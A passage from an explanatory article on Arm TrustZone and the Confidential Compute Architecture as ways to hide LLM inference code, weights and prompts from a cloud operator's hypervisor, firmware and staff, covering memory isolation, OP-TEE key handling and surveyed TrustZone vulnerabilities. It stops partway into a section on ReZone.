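# Arm trusted execution environments for hiding server-side AI inference code from the host

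## What it means to hide inference code from the machine that runs it

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a computer whose contents the rest of the machine, including the software that normally runs it, cannot read or change. Companies use TEEs to run programs on hardware that somebody else controls. Arm designs processors that other companies build into phones, cars and a growing number of servers. It offers two kinds of TEE. TrustZone splits the processor into a normal world and a secure world, and software in the normal world cannot access the secure world's memory. The newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) protects whole virtual machines, which Arm calls realms.

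A firm, for example, has written its own program for serving a language model and doesn't want anyone to copy it. The firm rents an Arm server as a tenant of a cloud operator, the company that owns and runs the machine. It loads the program and a model with 8 billion parameters, which fills about 16 GB of memory at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight. Customers send prompts over the network and get replies. Running a trained model like this is called inference, and the program that does it, including its logic for queuing requests and managing memory, is the inference code. By default, the cloud operator can read all of this code without breaking into the server.

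### How a server runs a rented virtual machine

The firm usually gets a virtual machine rather than the bare machine. The operator runs a hypervisor, a program that creates virtual machines and shares the hardware among them. The firm installs an operating system (the guest operating system) in its virtual machine, much as it would on its own computer.

Arm processors rank software by privilege, in four exception levels. Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2022), in the volume on the exception model, gives the usual arrangement, which in the firm's case looks like this:

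| Level | What usually runs there | On the rented server | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EL0 | Applications | The serving program | The firm |
| EL1 | Operating system | Linux inside the virtual machine | The firm |
| EL2 | Hypervisor | The operator's hypervisor | The cloud operator |
| EL3 | Firmware, including the monitor that switches the processor between worlds | The server's firmware | The chip maker, the server maker or the operator |

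A program cannot raise its own privilege level. The level rises only when the processor takes an exception, such as an interrupt or a deliberate call for service, and the processor then jumps to code that the more privileged software chose in advance. Software at a higher level can also access the registers that configure the levels below it, but software at a lower level triggers an exception if it tries to access those of a higher level. So the firm controls EL0 and EL1 inside its own virtual machine, but not EL2 or EL3.

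The same ranking applies to memory, through two-stage address translation. Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor's memory management unit translates into real addresses in the memory chips. It does this one page at a time, a page being a small fixed block of memory. If the serving program reads a weight on page 700 of its own address space, the guest operating system's stage 1 tables map that page to, say, page 40 of what looks like physical memory from inside the virtual machine. The hypervisor's stage 2 tables then map page 40 to page 9,120 of the real chips. With pages of 4 KB, a common size, the firm's weights fill roughly 4 million pages, and the hypervisor's tables cover all of them.

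Stage 2 protects tenants from each other. Arm (2019) gives the example of two competitors who share a physical machine in a data centre and cannot access each other's data, because neither virtual machine's stage 2 tables lead to the other's pages. But stage 2 does not protect tenants from the hypervisor, whose own memory accesses do not pass through it. To read the firm's page 40, the hypervisor looks up page 9,120 in tables it wrote itself, maps that page into its own address space and copies it. The guest operating system cannot prevent this, because the permissions it sets at stage 1 apply only to its own virtual machine's accesses, and it gets no signal that the page was copied. The hypervisor also saves the processor's registers whenever it pauses one virtual machine to run another, so it can see intermediate values in a calculation.

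The CCA volume of Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2022) states that the hypervisor on a platform without CCA has access to a virtual machine's memory, so this access is expected behavior rather than a flaw. García-Tobin (2021), in *Unlocking the power of data with Arm CCA*, describes the ordinary supervisor (a kernel or hypervisor) as having both the right to manage a program's resources and the right to access their contents. A cloud operator needs to allocate memory and processor time, but it does not obviously need to read what tenants store in that memory. Older designs give the supervisor both rights because they cannot separate them.

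Careful programming by the firm doesn't help much either. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of hardware protection for AI agents, point out that a provider with hypervisor access can read the weights and the user's context in plaintext whatever protections the application adds. The program may encrypt its files, but it has to decrypt them in memory before it can use them, and the hypervisor can read that memory.

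### Code, weights, prompts and keys

The firm has several secrets in that memory. Its inference code is small compared with the weights, and much of the code's value is in its ideas, so a rival's engineer could learn the method by reading it once, without keeping a copy. Reading a few thousand weights reveals little, but a complete copy is a working model, and the weights stay in memory for as long as the service runs. Prompts, replies and the working data that the model keeps for each conversation change from second to second. Keys are often only about 32 bytes long, but they give access to the other secrets. One key decrypts the disk that holds the weights, and another secures the connection that carries the prompts. An attacker who copies the disk and its key can get the weights without searching 16 GB of live memory.

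The code and weights belong to the firm, and the prompts belong to its customers. In *Confidential Computing on Arm*, written for the Arm software organisation Linaro, Mordaunt (2026) describes an arrangement that hides the weights from the host and also hides the user's prompt from the model's owner, which here is the firm. The host means everything on the server outside the tenant's protected environment: the hypervisor, the host operating system, the management software and the staff who run them.

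A firm's wish to keep its inference code secret conflicts with its customers' wish to be sure that the code does not log their prompts. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes services that publish their source code so that an auditor can match it against hardware-signed evidence of what is running. Customers lose this check if the code is secret. The firm could presumably let an auditor whom both sides trust read the code in private, but customers would then be relying on the auditor.

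Three groups have reason to want some version of this protection. Model owners who place weights on other people's machines are the clearest case. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes an enterprise that wants to run a model on its own infrastructure, next to its sensitive records, and a model provider that wants only an approved serving application to be able to use the confidential weights.

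Since November 2026, customers with private prompts have had a new reason to hide them from the host. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services over several months. Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake cloud credentials tied to an empty account, so the researchers could trace any attempt to use the credentials back to the prompt. They found three breaches at providers, and they also found providers that ignored customers' settings against keeping data. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many such providers, then removed three of them and withdrew "zero data retention" status from 125 endpoints (*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, 2026).

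OpenRouter did not name the three providers, but Miller identifies one as apparently Phala, which runs only TEE-based inference. Its breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, and the attacker also got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE, so the attacker did not have to break the hardware protection.

The last group is outside evaluators. Kang (2026) notes in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that AI safety auditors who test models with private benchmarks have to trust the inference provider with those benchmarks. If the questions leak into a later model's training data, a good score on them no longer means much.

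### Hidden from whom

The term "the host" covers people and programs with different powers, and a protection that stops one may not stop another.

Security engineers usually have a compromised hypervisor in mind. An attacker, perhaps another tenant on the same machine, exploits a bug to take over the hypervisor and can then use the stage 2 tables as described above. The cloud operator is also a victim in this case, and will patch the bug if it learns of it.

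Patching doesn't protect against administrators, because the operator's own staff can typically snapshot a virtual machine's memory or copy its disk with ordinary management tools and a valid login. An administrator might be dishonest or might be following a court order. Knight (2023), in *How Arm is making it easier to build platforms*, lists misuse by third-party administrators and foreign state access among the threats that designers typically consider. On an ordinary server, only a contract and the operator's internal rules protect the tenant from an administrator.

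A server normally starts under the control of a small security processor, which checks that the firmware is authentic before it lets the main processor run. Whoever holds the firmware signing key can therefore get altered firmware accepted, and that firmware runs at EL3, beneath the hypervisor and any protection the monitor enforces. The signer may be the chip maker, the server maker or the cloud operator. If it is the cloud operator, a design that shuts out the operator's hypervisor but relies on the operator's firmware still requires trusting the operator.

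Someone with physical access to the machine can attack it without running any software on it. They can chill the memory modules, pull them out and read them elsewhere, or attach a probe to the wires between memory and processor. Physical attackers range from a technician with a screwdriver to a laboratory with an electron microscope, and a sensible design distinguishes between them.

A single cloud operator may be all of these parties at once. It wrote the hypervisor, employs the administrators, owns the building and may sign some of the firmware. So "unreadable" always has to mean unreadable by a named party. Full-disk encryption makes the firm's weights unreadable by someone who steals the disk, but not by the hypervisor. Vendors' claims also depend on which parties they cover. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that when the Canadian company Cohere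 began to offer confidential inference in September 2026, its director of serving inference named Cohere, the cloud provider and the cluster operator as the parties shut out of customers' data. The chip makers are not on that list and could hardly be, since the protection depends on their hardware. Cohere uses Intel or AMD processors with Nvidia GPUs, and nothing from Arm.

### Confidential computing and the trusted computing base

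Security engineers divide what a system can protect into confidentiality (unauthorised parties cannot read something), integrity (they cannot alter it undetected) and availability (it keeps working when its users need it). The firm mainly wants confidentiality, but it also needs integrity, because a host that could change the serving program without being able to read it might insert a few instructions that send every prompt to an outside address. Neither TrustZone nor CCA can guarantee availability, because the operator can always switch the machine off or deny the virtual machine processor time. Mordaunt summarises CCA as leaving availability to the host, but not confidentiality or integrity.

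Engineers also distinguish three states of data: stored on a disk, sent over a network, and in use, meaning in memory and in the processor while a program works on it. Encryption has long protected data in the first two states. Data in use is harder to protect because an ordinary processor can only execute plaintext instructions on plaintext numbers. Some methods, the best known being homomorphic encryption, compute directly on encrypted data, but Forough and colleagues put the slowdown from such cryptographic approaches at a factor of roughly 100 to 10,000. A reply that takes the firm's server one second would then take between 100 seconds and almost three hours.

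The remaining option is hardware. The usual definition of confidential computing comes from the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2020). The Consortium, an industry group under the Linux Foundation, defines it as protecting data in use by "performing computation in a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". "Hardware-based" excludes environments that rest on software alone, on the reasoning that an attacker who controls any layer can get around protections in the layers above it. "Attested", which the Consortium added in November 2022, means that the environment can supply signed evidence of what hardware, firmware and software it is running. Without that evidence, a tenant has only the operator's assurance that the protection is switched on.

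The trusted computing base, or TCB, is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for a protection to hold. On an ordinary cloud server it is very large. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022) lists the hardware, the firmware of the core and of the peripheral devices, the host operating system, the hypervisor and the provider's orchestration system, which decides what runs where. The Consortium aims to reduce this to the hardware and the protected application. It also describes the TCB as a rough measure of how many lines of code a user needs to trust, which is useful for comparing designs but leaves out the signers and the chips. Knight mentions another approach, which keeps the hypervisor privileged but makes it small, open to inspection and verifiable, so that tenants have better grounds for trusting it. The hypervisor then remains in the TCB, and any mistake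 in it can still harm the tenant.

The tenant's own software stays in the TCB whatever the hardware, so a flaw in that software can let an attacker in even when the host is kept out. Miller reports that in early November 2026 an attacker ran malicious code at the provider NEAR AI through SGLang, an open-source program for serving models that was running inside the TEE. One of SGLang's administrative routes could execute incoming data as code, and NEAR AI had never set the password meant to guard it.

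The Confidential Computing Consortium's stated goal is to make attacks by a platform's owner or operator no longer economically or logically worthwhile. It does not promise absolute security. Its scope includes attacks by host software and basic physical attacks, such as reading chilled memory chips or monitoring the memory bus. It excludes denial of service, tampering during chip manufacture, and invasive physical attacks such as scraping a chip open. The Consortium acknowledges that vendors set some of these limits differently.

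The Consortium requires a TEE to give some assurance of data confidentiality, data integrity and code integrity, but not of code confidentiality, which a firm needs if its main secret is its program. It lists code confidentiality only among the properties a TEE "may" also provide. In its comparison of technologies, it answers yes for a typical hardware TEE but remarks that this may require work. The difficulty is that a host that loads a program into a protected environment from an ordinary disk image can read the whole image first. To keep the serving program secret, the firm has to start the environment with something it does not mind the host seeing, then send in the real code encrypted.

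## How TrustZone separates the secure world from the hypervisor

According to *Architecting a more Secure world with isolation and virtualization* (Mann, 2018), TrustZone has been part of the Arm architecture since 2003. The normal world holds Linux, its applications and, on a server, the hypervisor. The secure world holds a small operating system and a few services, which on phones typically handle payments, protected video and encryption keys. If the firm could run its serving program in the secure world, the cloud operator's hypervisor could not read it.

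### Security states and addresses

Each processor core has a security state, either Secure or Non-secure, in addition to its exception level. According to Arm's guide to TrustZone, the NS bit in an EL3 register sets the state for EL0, EL1 and EL2, with 0 for Secure and 1 for Non-secure. EL3 itself is always Secure. Linux in the firm's virtual machine and a trusted operating system in the secure world can therefore both run at EL1, but in different states. The operator's hypervisor runs at EL2 in Non-secure state and cannot change the bit because it lacks the privilege to write to EL3's registers.

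TrustZone also gives the processor two physical address spaces. Page 5,000 in the secure space and page 5,000 in the non-secure space count as different locations, even on a machine with one set of memory chips. Arm suggests thinking of the world as an extra address bit. In Non-secure state, the memory management unit always produces a non-secure address, whatever the translation tables contain. In Secure state, every table entry has an NS bit, so the trusted operating system can choose the address space for each page.

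The processor's caches need the same separation because they hold recent copies of data from both worlds. Each cache line has a tag that records its physical address and address space. A non-secure request for page 5,000 never matches a secure line for page 5,000, so the hypervisor cannot read secret data from the cache. Normal-world software cannot discard or flush secure lines either.

### The non-secure signal and the address-space controller

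Every memory request that leaves the processor carries a one-bit signal on the bus, the wiring that connects the processor to memory and devices. The bit is 0 for the secure address space and 1 for the non-secure one. The processor sets the bit from the translated address, so software in the normal world can only send a 1.

The processor labels each request, and the memory system accepts or refuses it. For a simple device such as a timer, the interconnect (the hardware that routes requests) can reserve the whole device for one world and return a fault to requests from the other. Main memory usually serves both worlds, so chip designers put a TrustZone address-space controller in front of it. The controller divides the memory into regions and checks each request's label against the permissions of the region it targets.

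Arm's TZC-400 is a controller of this kind with nine regions. *Filters*, from a Microchip processor manual, explains how firmware sets it up. Region 0 is a background region that sets the limits of accessible memory and its default permission. Firmware can add up to eight regions on top of it, provided these don't overlap each other. Each region has separate permissions for non-secure reads and writes, both off by default. After a reset, the controller blocks all access to main memory until firmware configures it. Its control registers accept only secure requests, so the hypervisor cannot change the regions.

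On servers, the memory controller may perform the same function. Trusted Firmware-A, an open-source reference implementation of low-level firmware for Arm machines, sets the TrustZone regions in the DMC-620 memory controller on several of Arm's infrastructure reference platforms.

With so few regions, firmware can do little to change the layout later. *SoK*, a comparison of TrustZone and CCA by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, notes that once all the regions are in use, the secure world can grow only if its boundaries move, which may disturb memory that the normal world is using. It concludes that in practice the layout is fixed at boot. To hold the firm's whole model, a server would have to set aside more than 16 GB for the secure world before starting Linux, and it could not easily let other tenants use that memory afterwards. CCA's granule protection check avoids this by tracking memory in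 small blocks.

### Devices, interrupts and debugging

Many devices read and write memory without going through the processor. A network card, for example, does this to deliver incoming data. If the hypervisor could make the network card copy page 5,000 and send it out, the processor's separation would do little to protect that page.

The network card's requests must therefore carry the non-secure signal too. Chip designers can wire the signal permanently to one value, or let secure firmware set it in a register at boot. A more flexible option is a system memory management unit (SMMU), which translates addresses for devices much as the ordinary memory management unit does for the processor. In each case, the address-space controller receives the card's request for secure memory as non-secure and blocks it.

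A separate TrustZone protection controller assigns each peripheral to the secure or normal world. According to Huang and colleagues, this controller has three eight-bit registers, so it can manage at most 24 peripherals. It can reassign a peripheral while the machine is running, but only as a whole.

The interrupt controller also distinguishes between the worlds. Only secure requests can change the settings of a secure interrupt, and the hypervisor reads those settings as zeros. If a secure interrupt arrives while the hypervisor is running, the processor enters EL3 so that the monitor can switch worlds and let secure software handle the interrupt.

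Debugging hardware could bypass this separation because it lets engineers inspect a running processor from outside. Arm's design has separate enable signals for debugging in the secure and non-secure states. A chip maker can leave secure debugging on during development, then blow a fuse during manufacture to disable it permanently. Some makers instead use an authentication module that lets approved engineers turn debugging back on. Anyone who can pass that authentication can then inspect secure software.

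### The monitor call

The only way from one world to the other leads through EL3. Software usually asks for the switch with the Secure Monitor Call (SMC) instruction, which applications at EL0 cannot execute. When an ordinary application wants a service from the secure world, the sequence is:

1. The application puts its request in a memory buffer and calls a driver in the Linux kernel.
2. The driver executes the SMC instruction at EL1. On a server, the hypervisor can intercept the call and decide whether to pass it on.
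3. The processor enters EL3, at an address that the monitor chose in advance.
4. The monitor saves the normal world's registers, loads the secure world's and sets the NS bit to 0.
5. The monitor returns from the exception into the trusted operating system, which reads the request and runs the service.

The monitor reverses the swap when the service finishes. The monitor's code has to save and load the registers because the processor has only one copy of its general-purpose and vector registers. If the monitor failed to replace a vector register that held part of a key, the hypervisor could read that part after the switch.

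The buffer in step 1 has to be in normal memory because the application cannot access any other. The host could therefore read a customer's prompt there, unless the customer encrypted it for the secure program. The host can also alter requests, possibly while the secure world is checking them. Hafnium's *Threat Model*, written for secure-world firmware described below, therefore requires the firmware to copy a message into its own memory before processing it.

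The normal world usually decides when the secure world runs. In the arrangement Arm describes, Linux schedules a placeholder process, which switches the processor to the secure world until the next interrupt or scheduler tick. A hostile host can refuse to schedule that process. Arm accepts this because the refusal stops a service but reveals no data. A designer who needs availability can give secure interrupts a higher priority.

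### Secure boot

The hardware described so far enforces whatever regions and settings the firmware gives it. A host that could install its own monitor would mark all memory as non-secure. Secure boot prevents this by checking each piece of firmware before it runs.

The chip first runs code from its internal read-only memory, which nobody can rewrite or replace. This code loads the second stage from flash storage and checks its signature. The second stage then sets up the main memory and loads and checks the trusted operating system and the normal world's firmware. Trusted Firmware-A's *Firmware Design* describes such a sequence for Arm's development platforms. On some of these platforms, the firmware also programs the TrustZone controller to reserve a secure region of the main memory.

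The chip needs the signer's public key to check a signature. On-chip storage is expensive, so manufacturers often keep the key in flash and only a short hash of it in one-time-programmable memory, which they write in the factory. If an attacker replaces the key in flash, the new key won't match the hash. A counter that can only go up stops the attacker from reinstalling an old version that has a valid signature but a known flaw. For example, if version 4 fixed a bug in version 3, the counter records that the machine has moved past version 3.

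A machine can continue starting up after some checks fail. In Arm's example, a phone that cannot verify its trusted operating system starts without it. The user loses services such as key management but can still use the phone. A failure in the second stage usually stops the machine from starting.

A valid signature shows only that the holder of the signing key, possibly the operator itself, approved the firmware, which may still contain bugs.

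### OP-TEE and encrypted applications

OP-TEE is an open-source trusted operating system that ST-Ericsson originally developed and Linaro now hosts. Its kernel runs at EL1 and its programs, called trusted applications, run at EL0, both in Secure state, so the kernel can control them as Linux controls ordinary programs. In the normal world, OP-TEE needs a Linux kernel driver and a helper process, tee-supplicant, which fetches files for it.

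Trusted applications usually sit as files in the normal world's file system. OP-TEE's *Trusted Applications* lists two formats that its build tools can produce. The simpler one carries a signature but no encryption, so the host cannot change the program undetected but can read all of it. The encrypted format hides the program as well, and it is the one the firm would need. The build script signs the program and then encrypts it with AES-GCM, a method that also produces a tag for detecting any change to the encrypted file. The server would load it as follows:

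1. An application in the normal world asks for the trusted application by its identifier.
2. The helper process reads the file into memory that both worlds share. The host sees only the encrypted version.
3. OP-TEE obtains the decryption key, copies the program into secure memory in decrypted form, and checks the tag and signature.
4. OP-TEE's loader prepares the program in secure memory and starts it.

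The host can still see the size of the file, when it loads and how often other software calls it.

The signature covers the unencrypted program, so a device can receive code encrypted with a temporary key and re-encrypt it with its own storage key without needing a new signature, as Linaro's *Protecting security critical firmware* explains.

The decryption key may be specific to one device or shared by a class of devices. With device-specific keys, a file copied from one server is useless on another, but the firm has to prepare a separate file for each machine. A shared key lets the firm send the same file to every machine in the class, but if that key leaks, the program is exposed on all of them.

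### Keys that belong to one chip

A device-specific key has to come from something that other machines lack, usually a secret key in the chip's one-time-programmable memory. STMicroelectronics' *Hardware Unique Key overview* describes this solution for STM32 processors. No other chip can decrypt data encrypted under this key. STMicroelectronics recommends deriving separate keys from it instead of using it directly, so that an attacker who finds one of them does not get everything.

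OP-TEE's *Secure storage* shows how the trusted operating system derives keys for the files that trusted applications save. The system uses HMAC-SHA256, which turns a key and some other data into a new key. Someone who has the new key cannot recover the original from it.

| Key | How OP-TEE makes it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware-unique key (HUK) | Reads it from the chip | Source of the storage key |
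| Secure storage key (SSK) | HMAC-SHA256(HUK, chip ID and a fixed string) | Source of each application's key |
| Application storage key (TSK) | HMAC-SHA256(SSK, application's identifier) | Encrypts file keys |
| File encryption key (FEK) | Generates it at random for each file | Encrypts one file |

If the serving program saves a key for decrypting the weights, OP-TEE encrypts it and gives the encrypted file to the helper process, which stores it on the Linux file system. The host can copy or delete the file but can't decrypt it. Each trusted application on the chip has its own identifier, so each has its own storage key.

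The host might also replace the file with an old copy. OP-TEE can detect this if the machine has a replay-protected memory block, a part of some flash chips that accepts only authenticated writes and counts them. Without one, OP-TEE has no protection against this rollback. The same applies to trusted applications, so the host could restore an old version with a security hole that the firm has since fixed.

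All of this depends on a secret hardware key, which OP-TEE's default setup lacks. OP-TEE's storage documentation warns that no platform in the project can retrieve a real hardware-unique key, because vendors treat the method as sensitive, and that every platform uses a constant instead. The warning is too broad, since STMicroelectronics documents a real key for its own chips, but it applies to anyone who builds the public code without adding the vendor's code for retrieving the key.

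The defaults for encrypted applications are no safer. *core* (Garg, 2019), the source code change that added support for loading them, derives the decryption key from the hardware-unique key unless the platform supplies another. On the build side, Garg's *TA dev kit* derives the default encryption key from a hardware key of 16 zero bytes, so anyone with the source code can compute that key and decrypt the program. According to the build instructions in OP-TEE's *Trusted Applications*, the default signing key is a test key whose private half comes with the source code, so anyone can sign programs with it too. A firm that relied on OP-TEE would have to confirm that the server's builder had replaced all three.

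### S-EL2, a hypervisor for the secure world

Before Armv8.4, TrustZone's secure world had no hypervisor level. This became a problem as chip makers, device makers and software vendors all put code there. Mann explains that software at Secure EL1 could not be isolated from the rest of the system, which made secure-world code difficult and costly to audit.

*ReZone* (2022) shows that this let the trusted operating system map memory belonging to Linux, any trusted application or the monitor by writing entries in its own translation tables. The address-space controller does not block access to that memory, because it receives the same secure signal whether a request comes from EL1 or EL3. The trusted operating system can also reprogram the controller. An attacker who takes over a trusted application and then the trusted operating system therefore controls the whole machine.

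Armv8.4 added an optional EL2 in Secure state, S-EL2. It usually runs a secure partition manager, a small program that divides the secure world into partitions, each with its own trusted operating system or service. Hafnium is the open reference version. It uses stage 2 tables in the way the operator's hypervisor does, with one set for the secure addresses that a partition uses and another for the non-secure ones. Hafnium can thus prevent a partition from reaching the following:

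- the memory of other partitions
- the monitor and Hafnium itself
- normal-world memory that nobody has shared with it, such as the hypervisor's own

It also limits devices. Each partition comes with a manifest that lists the memory regions each device may access, and Hafnium refuses the rest.

The partitions are still exposed to Hafnium, and everything is still exposed to the monitor at EL3. *ReZone* argues that this makes S-EL2 as over-privileged as the trusted operating system was before. That is true of the hardware, but much less code can have that privilege, and a bug in one vendor's trusted operating system no longer exposes the others. S-EL2 would let a server run the firm's program next to the operator's secure services without either having to trust the other. However, Hafnium's threat model assumes that the partitions are set up at boot, whereas cloud tenants arrive and leave throughout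 the day.

### The hypervisor tries to read secure memory

Suppose that the firm's decrypted program is in page 5,000, inside a region that boot firmware reserved for the secure world. The operator's hypervisor knows the page number and tries to read it:

1. It adds an entry for page 5,000 to its own translation tables. The tables are in normal memory, so nothing prevents this.
2. It executes an instruction to read from the new address. The memory management unit accepts the entry and, because the core is in Non-secure state, produces page 5,000 in the non-secure address space.
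3. The core searches its caches. A copy of the firm's code may be there, but it has a secure tag and does not match.
4. The request goes out on the bus with the non-secure signal set to 1.
5. The address-space controller finds that page 5,000 is in a region closed to non-secure reads, and refuses the request.

The hardware stops the read at step 5, before it reaches the memory chips. The response the hypervisor gets depends on how firmware configured the controller. Microchip's *Denied Transaction* describes one design, in which the controller always returns zeros instead of the data. The controller can report success, so that the page looks empty, or report an error, as if the memory did not exist. Either way, it can also send an interrupt to the secure operating system. If the hypervisor tries to write to the page, the controller discards the data.

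Some controllers have a faster mode that forwards a request to memory before the check is complete. Microchip forbids this mode on its chips because a refused request would cause visible activity at the memory ports, even though it would return no data.

The hypervisor's other tools don't give it access to secure memory either. Stage 2 tables let it control a virtual machine's addresses, but every address they produce is also non-secure. A monitor call enters EL3, but only at the monitor's own entry point. On the ordinary server, by contrast, nothing beneath the hypervisor checked whether it should be reading the firm's page 9,120.

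### The secure world reads normal memory

The trusted operating system can read page 9,120, which holds some of the firm's weights in an ordinary virtual machine. It adds an entry for the page to its translation tables and sets the entry's NS bit to 1. The memory management unit then produces a non-secure address, the request carries the non-secure signal, and the controller allows it as it would for the hypervisor. Neither the firm nor the hypervisor is notified. The read can also match a line that the virtual machine left in the cache, because the address is the same.

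If the NS bit were mistakenly set to 0 here, the request would be for page 9,120 in the secure address space, and the controller might refuse it. A settings file in Android KVM's copy of Arm's platform firmware denies secure requests to normal memory by default, with an exception for a security component that has to check firmware there. This setting catches mistakes but doesn't keep the trusted operating system out of normal memory, because it can always use the non-secure mapping.

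On a chip with S-EL2, a partition's request must also go through Hafnium's stage 2 tables, so the partition can read page 9,120 only if those tables include it. The tables don't restrict Hafnium or the monitor. A tenant whose virtual machine runs in the normal world therefore gains no protection from TrustZone, and the secure world's firmware can read its memory in addition to the hypervisor.

### What the guarantee covers

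If the firmware is sound, TrustZone prevents all software in the normal world, including the hypervisor, the host operating system and other tenants, from reading or changing secure memory. It also blocks any device that can send only non-secure requests. The operator's administrators are blocked too as long as they use ordinary management tools, because those tools, such as programs that take memory snapshots, run in the normal world.

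TrustZone protects code, weights and keys while they are in secure memory or the caches. It also protects register contents, if the monitor swaps them properly, and the peripherals and interrupts that firmware has assigned to the secure world. It does not protect files on the host's disk or prompts and replies that pass through shared buffers, so these depend on encryption.

The design assumes that the firmware can be trusted. The monitor and any software at S-EL2 can read everything in the secure world, as can the trusted operating system on systems without S-EL2. The tenant must also trust whoever signs this software, and trust the chip maker to have closed the debug ports. Hafnium's threat model assumes that the platform defends against cache-timing attacks, in which normal-world software infers secrets from the state of shared caches.

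TrustZone's protection also depends on the memory chips being physically secure. Arm advertises the TZC-400 as protecting external memory "against software attack", not physical attack. Huang and colleagues note that TrustZone has no built-in memory encryption, so an attacker who chills the memory modules can read the secure world's data in plaintext. Hafnium likewise relies on the hardware's builder to prevent probing of the memory bus and attacks that flip bits in the chips by stressing them. Memory inside the processor chip is much harder to get at, but Arm puts its typical size at a couple of hundred kilobytes, so the firm could keep its keys there but not its 16 GB of weights.

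## Whether TrustZone protects code from a cloud operator

TrustZone stops the operator's hypervisor from reading the firm's program in page 5,000. But the firm wants to hide the program from the cloud operator as a whole, not just from its hypervisor. TrustZone can do this only if six things are true:

1. The hypervisor cannot read secure memory.
2. The operator cannot run its own code in the secure world or at EL3.
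3. The firm can install its program in the secure world.
4. The other software there is isolated from the firm's program and free of exploitable bugs.
5. Nobody can read the memory chips directly.
6. The firm can verify all this remotely before it sends the code.

On an ordinary rented server, the first is true and the other five usually are not.

### Reading secure memory from the hypervisor

*TwinVisor* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2021) presents a design for protecting virtual machines with TrustZone. In one test, the hypervisor mapped a secure page and tried to read it, and the address-space controller raised an exception that went to the trusted firmware.

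Faulty hardware can break this protection. *ReZone* lists a hardware bug, CVE-2017-18282, that let the normal world access secure data. *Understanding the Prevailing Security Vulnerabilities in TrustZone-assisted TEE Systems* (Cerdeira, Santos and colleagues, 2020) describes an indirect attack called CLKSCREW, in which a malicious driver in the normal world pushes the processor's voltage and frequency past their limits. This causes errors in the secure world, which the attacker uses to extract keys. These are flaws in particular chips, and a firm can reasonably expect a well-built server to keep its hypervisor out of the secure world.

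### Who signs the firmware

An operator that installed its own monitor at EL3 could copy page 5,000 to normal memory, where the hypervisor could read it. Secure boot should prevent this, but only if someone other than the operator holds the firmware signing key and would refuse to sign a malicious monitor. A cloud company that designs its own servers may well hold that key. The firm is in a better position if a separate server maker holds it, though the server maker might still agree to sign because the operator is its customer.

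An operator without the key could look for a bug in secure boot, and it has many of its own machines to test attacks on. On the Amlogic S905 chip, the boot code checked that the boot image was intact but did not check its signature. Another flaw, in the code that reads certificates during startup, let an attacker load a crafted certificate and replace the secure world's software.

The operator might not need EL3. If it supplies the trusted operating system, it can use that system to reprogram the address-space controller and give the hypervisor access to the firm's memory.

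### Installing a tenant's program

A virtual machine gives the firm EL0 and EL1 in the normal world but normally no secure world, because the processor has only one for the whole machine. Mordaunt describes the secure world as a single, statically partitioned domain that the platform vendor typically owns. Even if the firm rented the entire server and ran its own hypervisor, it usually could not control what secure boot loads beneath that hypervisor.

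Vendors have a good reason to keep outsiders from installing trusted applications. Huang and colleagues explain that attackers can use a vulnerable trusted application to take over the Linux kernel. On a shared server, a bug in the firm's trusted application could expose every other tenant, so a careful operator would refuse to install it.

Even if the operator agreed, the firm would have to rewrite its serving program for a trusted operating system that offers few of Linux's functions and varies by vendor. If the model ran on a GPU, the GPU's driver would also have to move into the secure world, taking up secure memory and adding a large amount of code to the TCB.

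Memory would be a problem even without a GPU. *ReZone* used OP-TEE's default setup, which reserved 32 MB on a board with 4 GB. The firm's weights alone need about 500 times the reserved amount. The operator would have to reserve that much at boot, before knowing which tenants would want it.

### Bugs in the secure world

The firm's program would share the secure world with the operator's services and perhaps the chip maker's. To find out how such software fails, Cerdeira and colleagues collected 207 bug reports from 2013 to mid-2018. Most concerned TrustZone systems from Qualcomm, Trustonic, Huawei, Nvidia and Linaro. The researchers took 124 reports from public CVE databases, 36 from OP-TEE's source code, and the rest from Samsung's vulnerability database, scientific papers and other published reports. They also reverse-engineered some of the firmware to measure its size and see which defences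 it had.

Of the 124 CVE reports for the TrustZone systems, 53 were critical, 27 severe, 22 medium and 22 low by their standard severity scores. A critical bug normally lets an attacker completely break confidentiality or integrity in the secure world, the normal world or both. Linux had 1,647 CVE reports over the same period, but it is vastly larger, so the proportions are more informative than the totals. About 15% of the Linux reports were critical, against 43% for the TrustZone systems.

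The researchers also sorted 187 reports of implementation bugs by type:

| Type of bug | Reports |
|---|---|
| Trusted applications that mishandle inputs or outputs | 62 |
| Trusted kernels that mishandle inputs or outputs | 52 |
| Boot loaders that mishandle inputs or outputs | 5 |
| Monitors that mishandle inputs or outputs | 2 |
| Errors in memory protection | 32 |
| Errors in cryptography and other security mechanisms | 11 |
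| Wrong settings for peripherals | 8 |
| Errors when programs run at the same time | 11 |
| Leaks through a program's timing | 4 |

Almost two thirds of these bugs involve mishandled inputs or outputs. This puts the firm's code at risk because the host can send the secure world any input. One system call in Huawei's trusted kernel did not check its inputs at all, and an attacker could use it to overwrite memory in either world. The systems also had weaker defences than ordinary operating systems. None of them randomised where the trusted kernel sits in memory, a common way to make bugs harder to exploit.

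A cloud operator would also need fewer steps than a phone hacker. In one attack on Qualcomm's system, an ordinary Android app had to take over a media service and then exploit Linux's TrustZone driver to gain control of the kernel before it could exploit a bug in the monitor to run code in the trusted operating system. The operator already controls the host's kernel, so it could skip the first two steps.

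The survey covers mostly phone software, much of it now about a decade old, and gives no bug rate for Arm servers. Qualcomm accounts for 92 of the 124 CVE reports and all but one of the critical ones, but Cerdeira and colleagues warn that this may simply reflect more diligent reporting. The firm would still be unwise to assume that other software in the secure world has no exploitable bugs, so it would need a way to contain that software.

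### ReZone's attempt to contain the trusted operating system

*ReZone* proposes a way to limit the damage from a compromised trusted operating system. Each trusted operating system gets its own zone and can access only its own memory and a buffer it shares with Linux.

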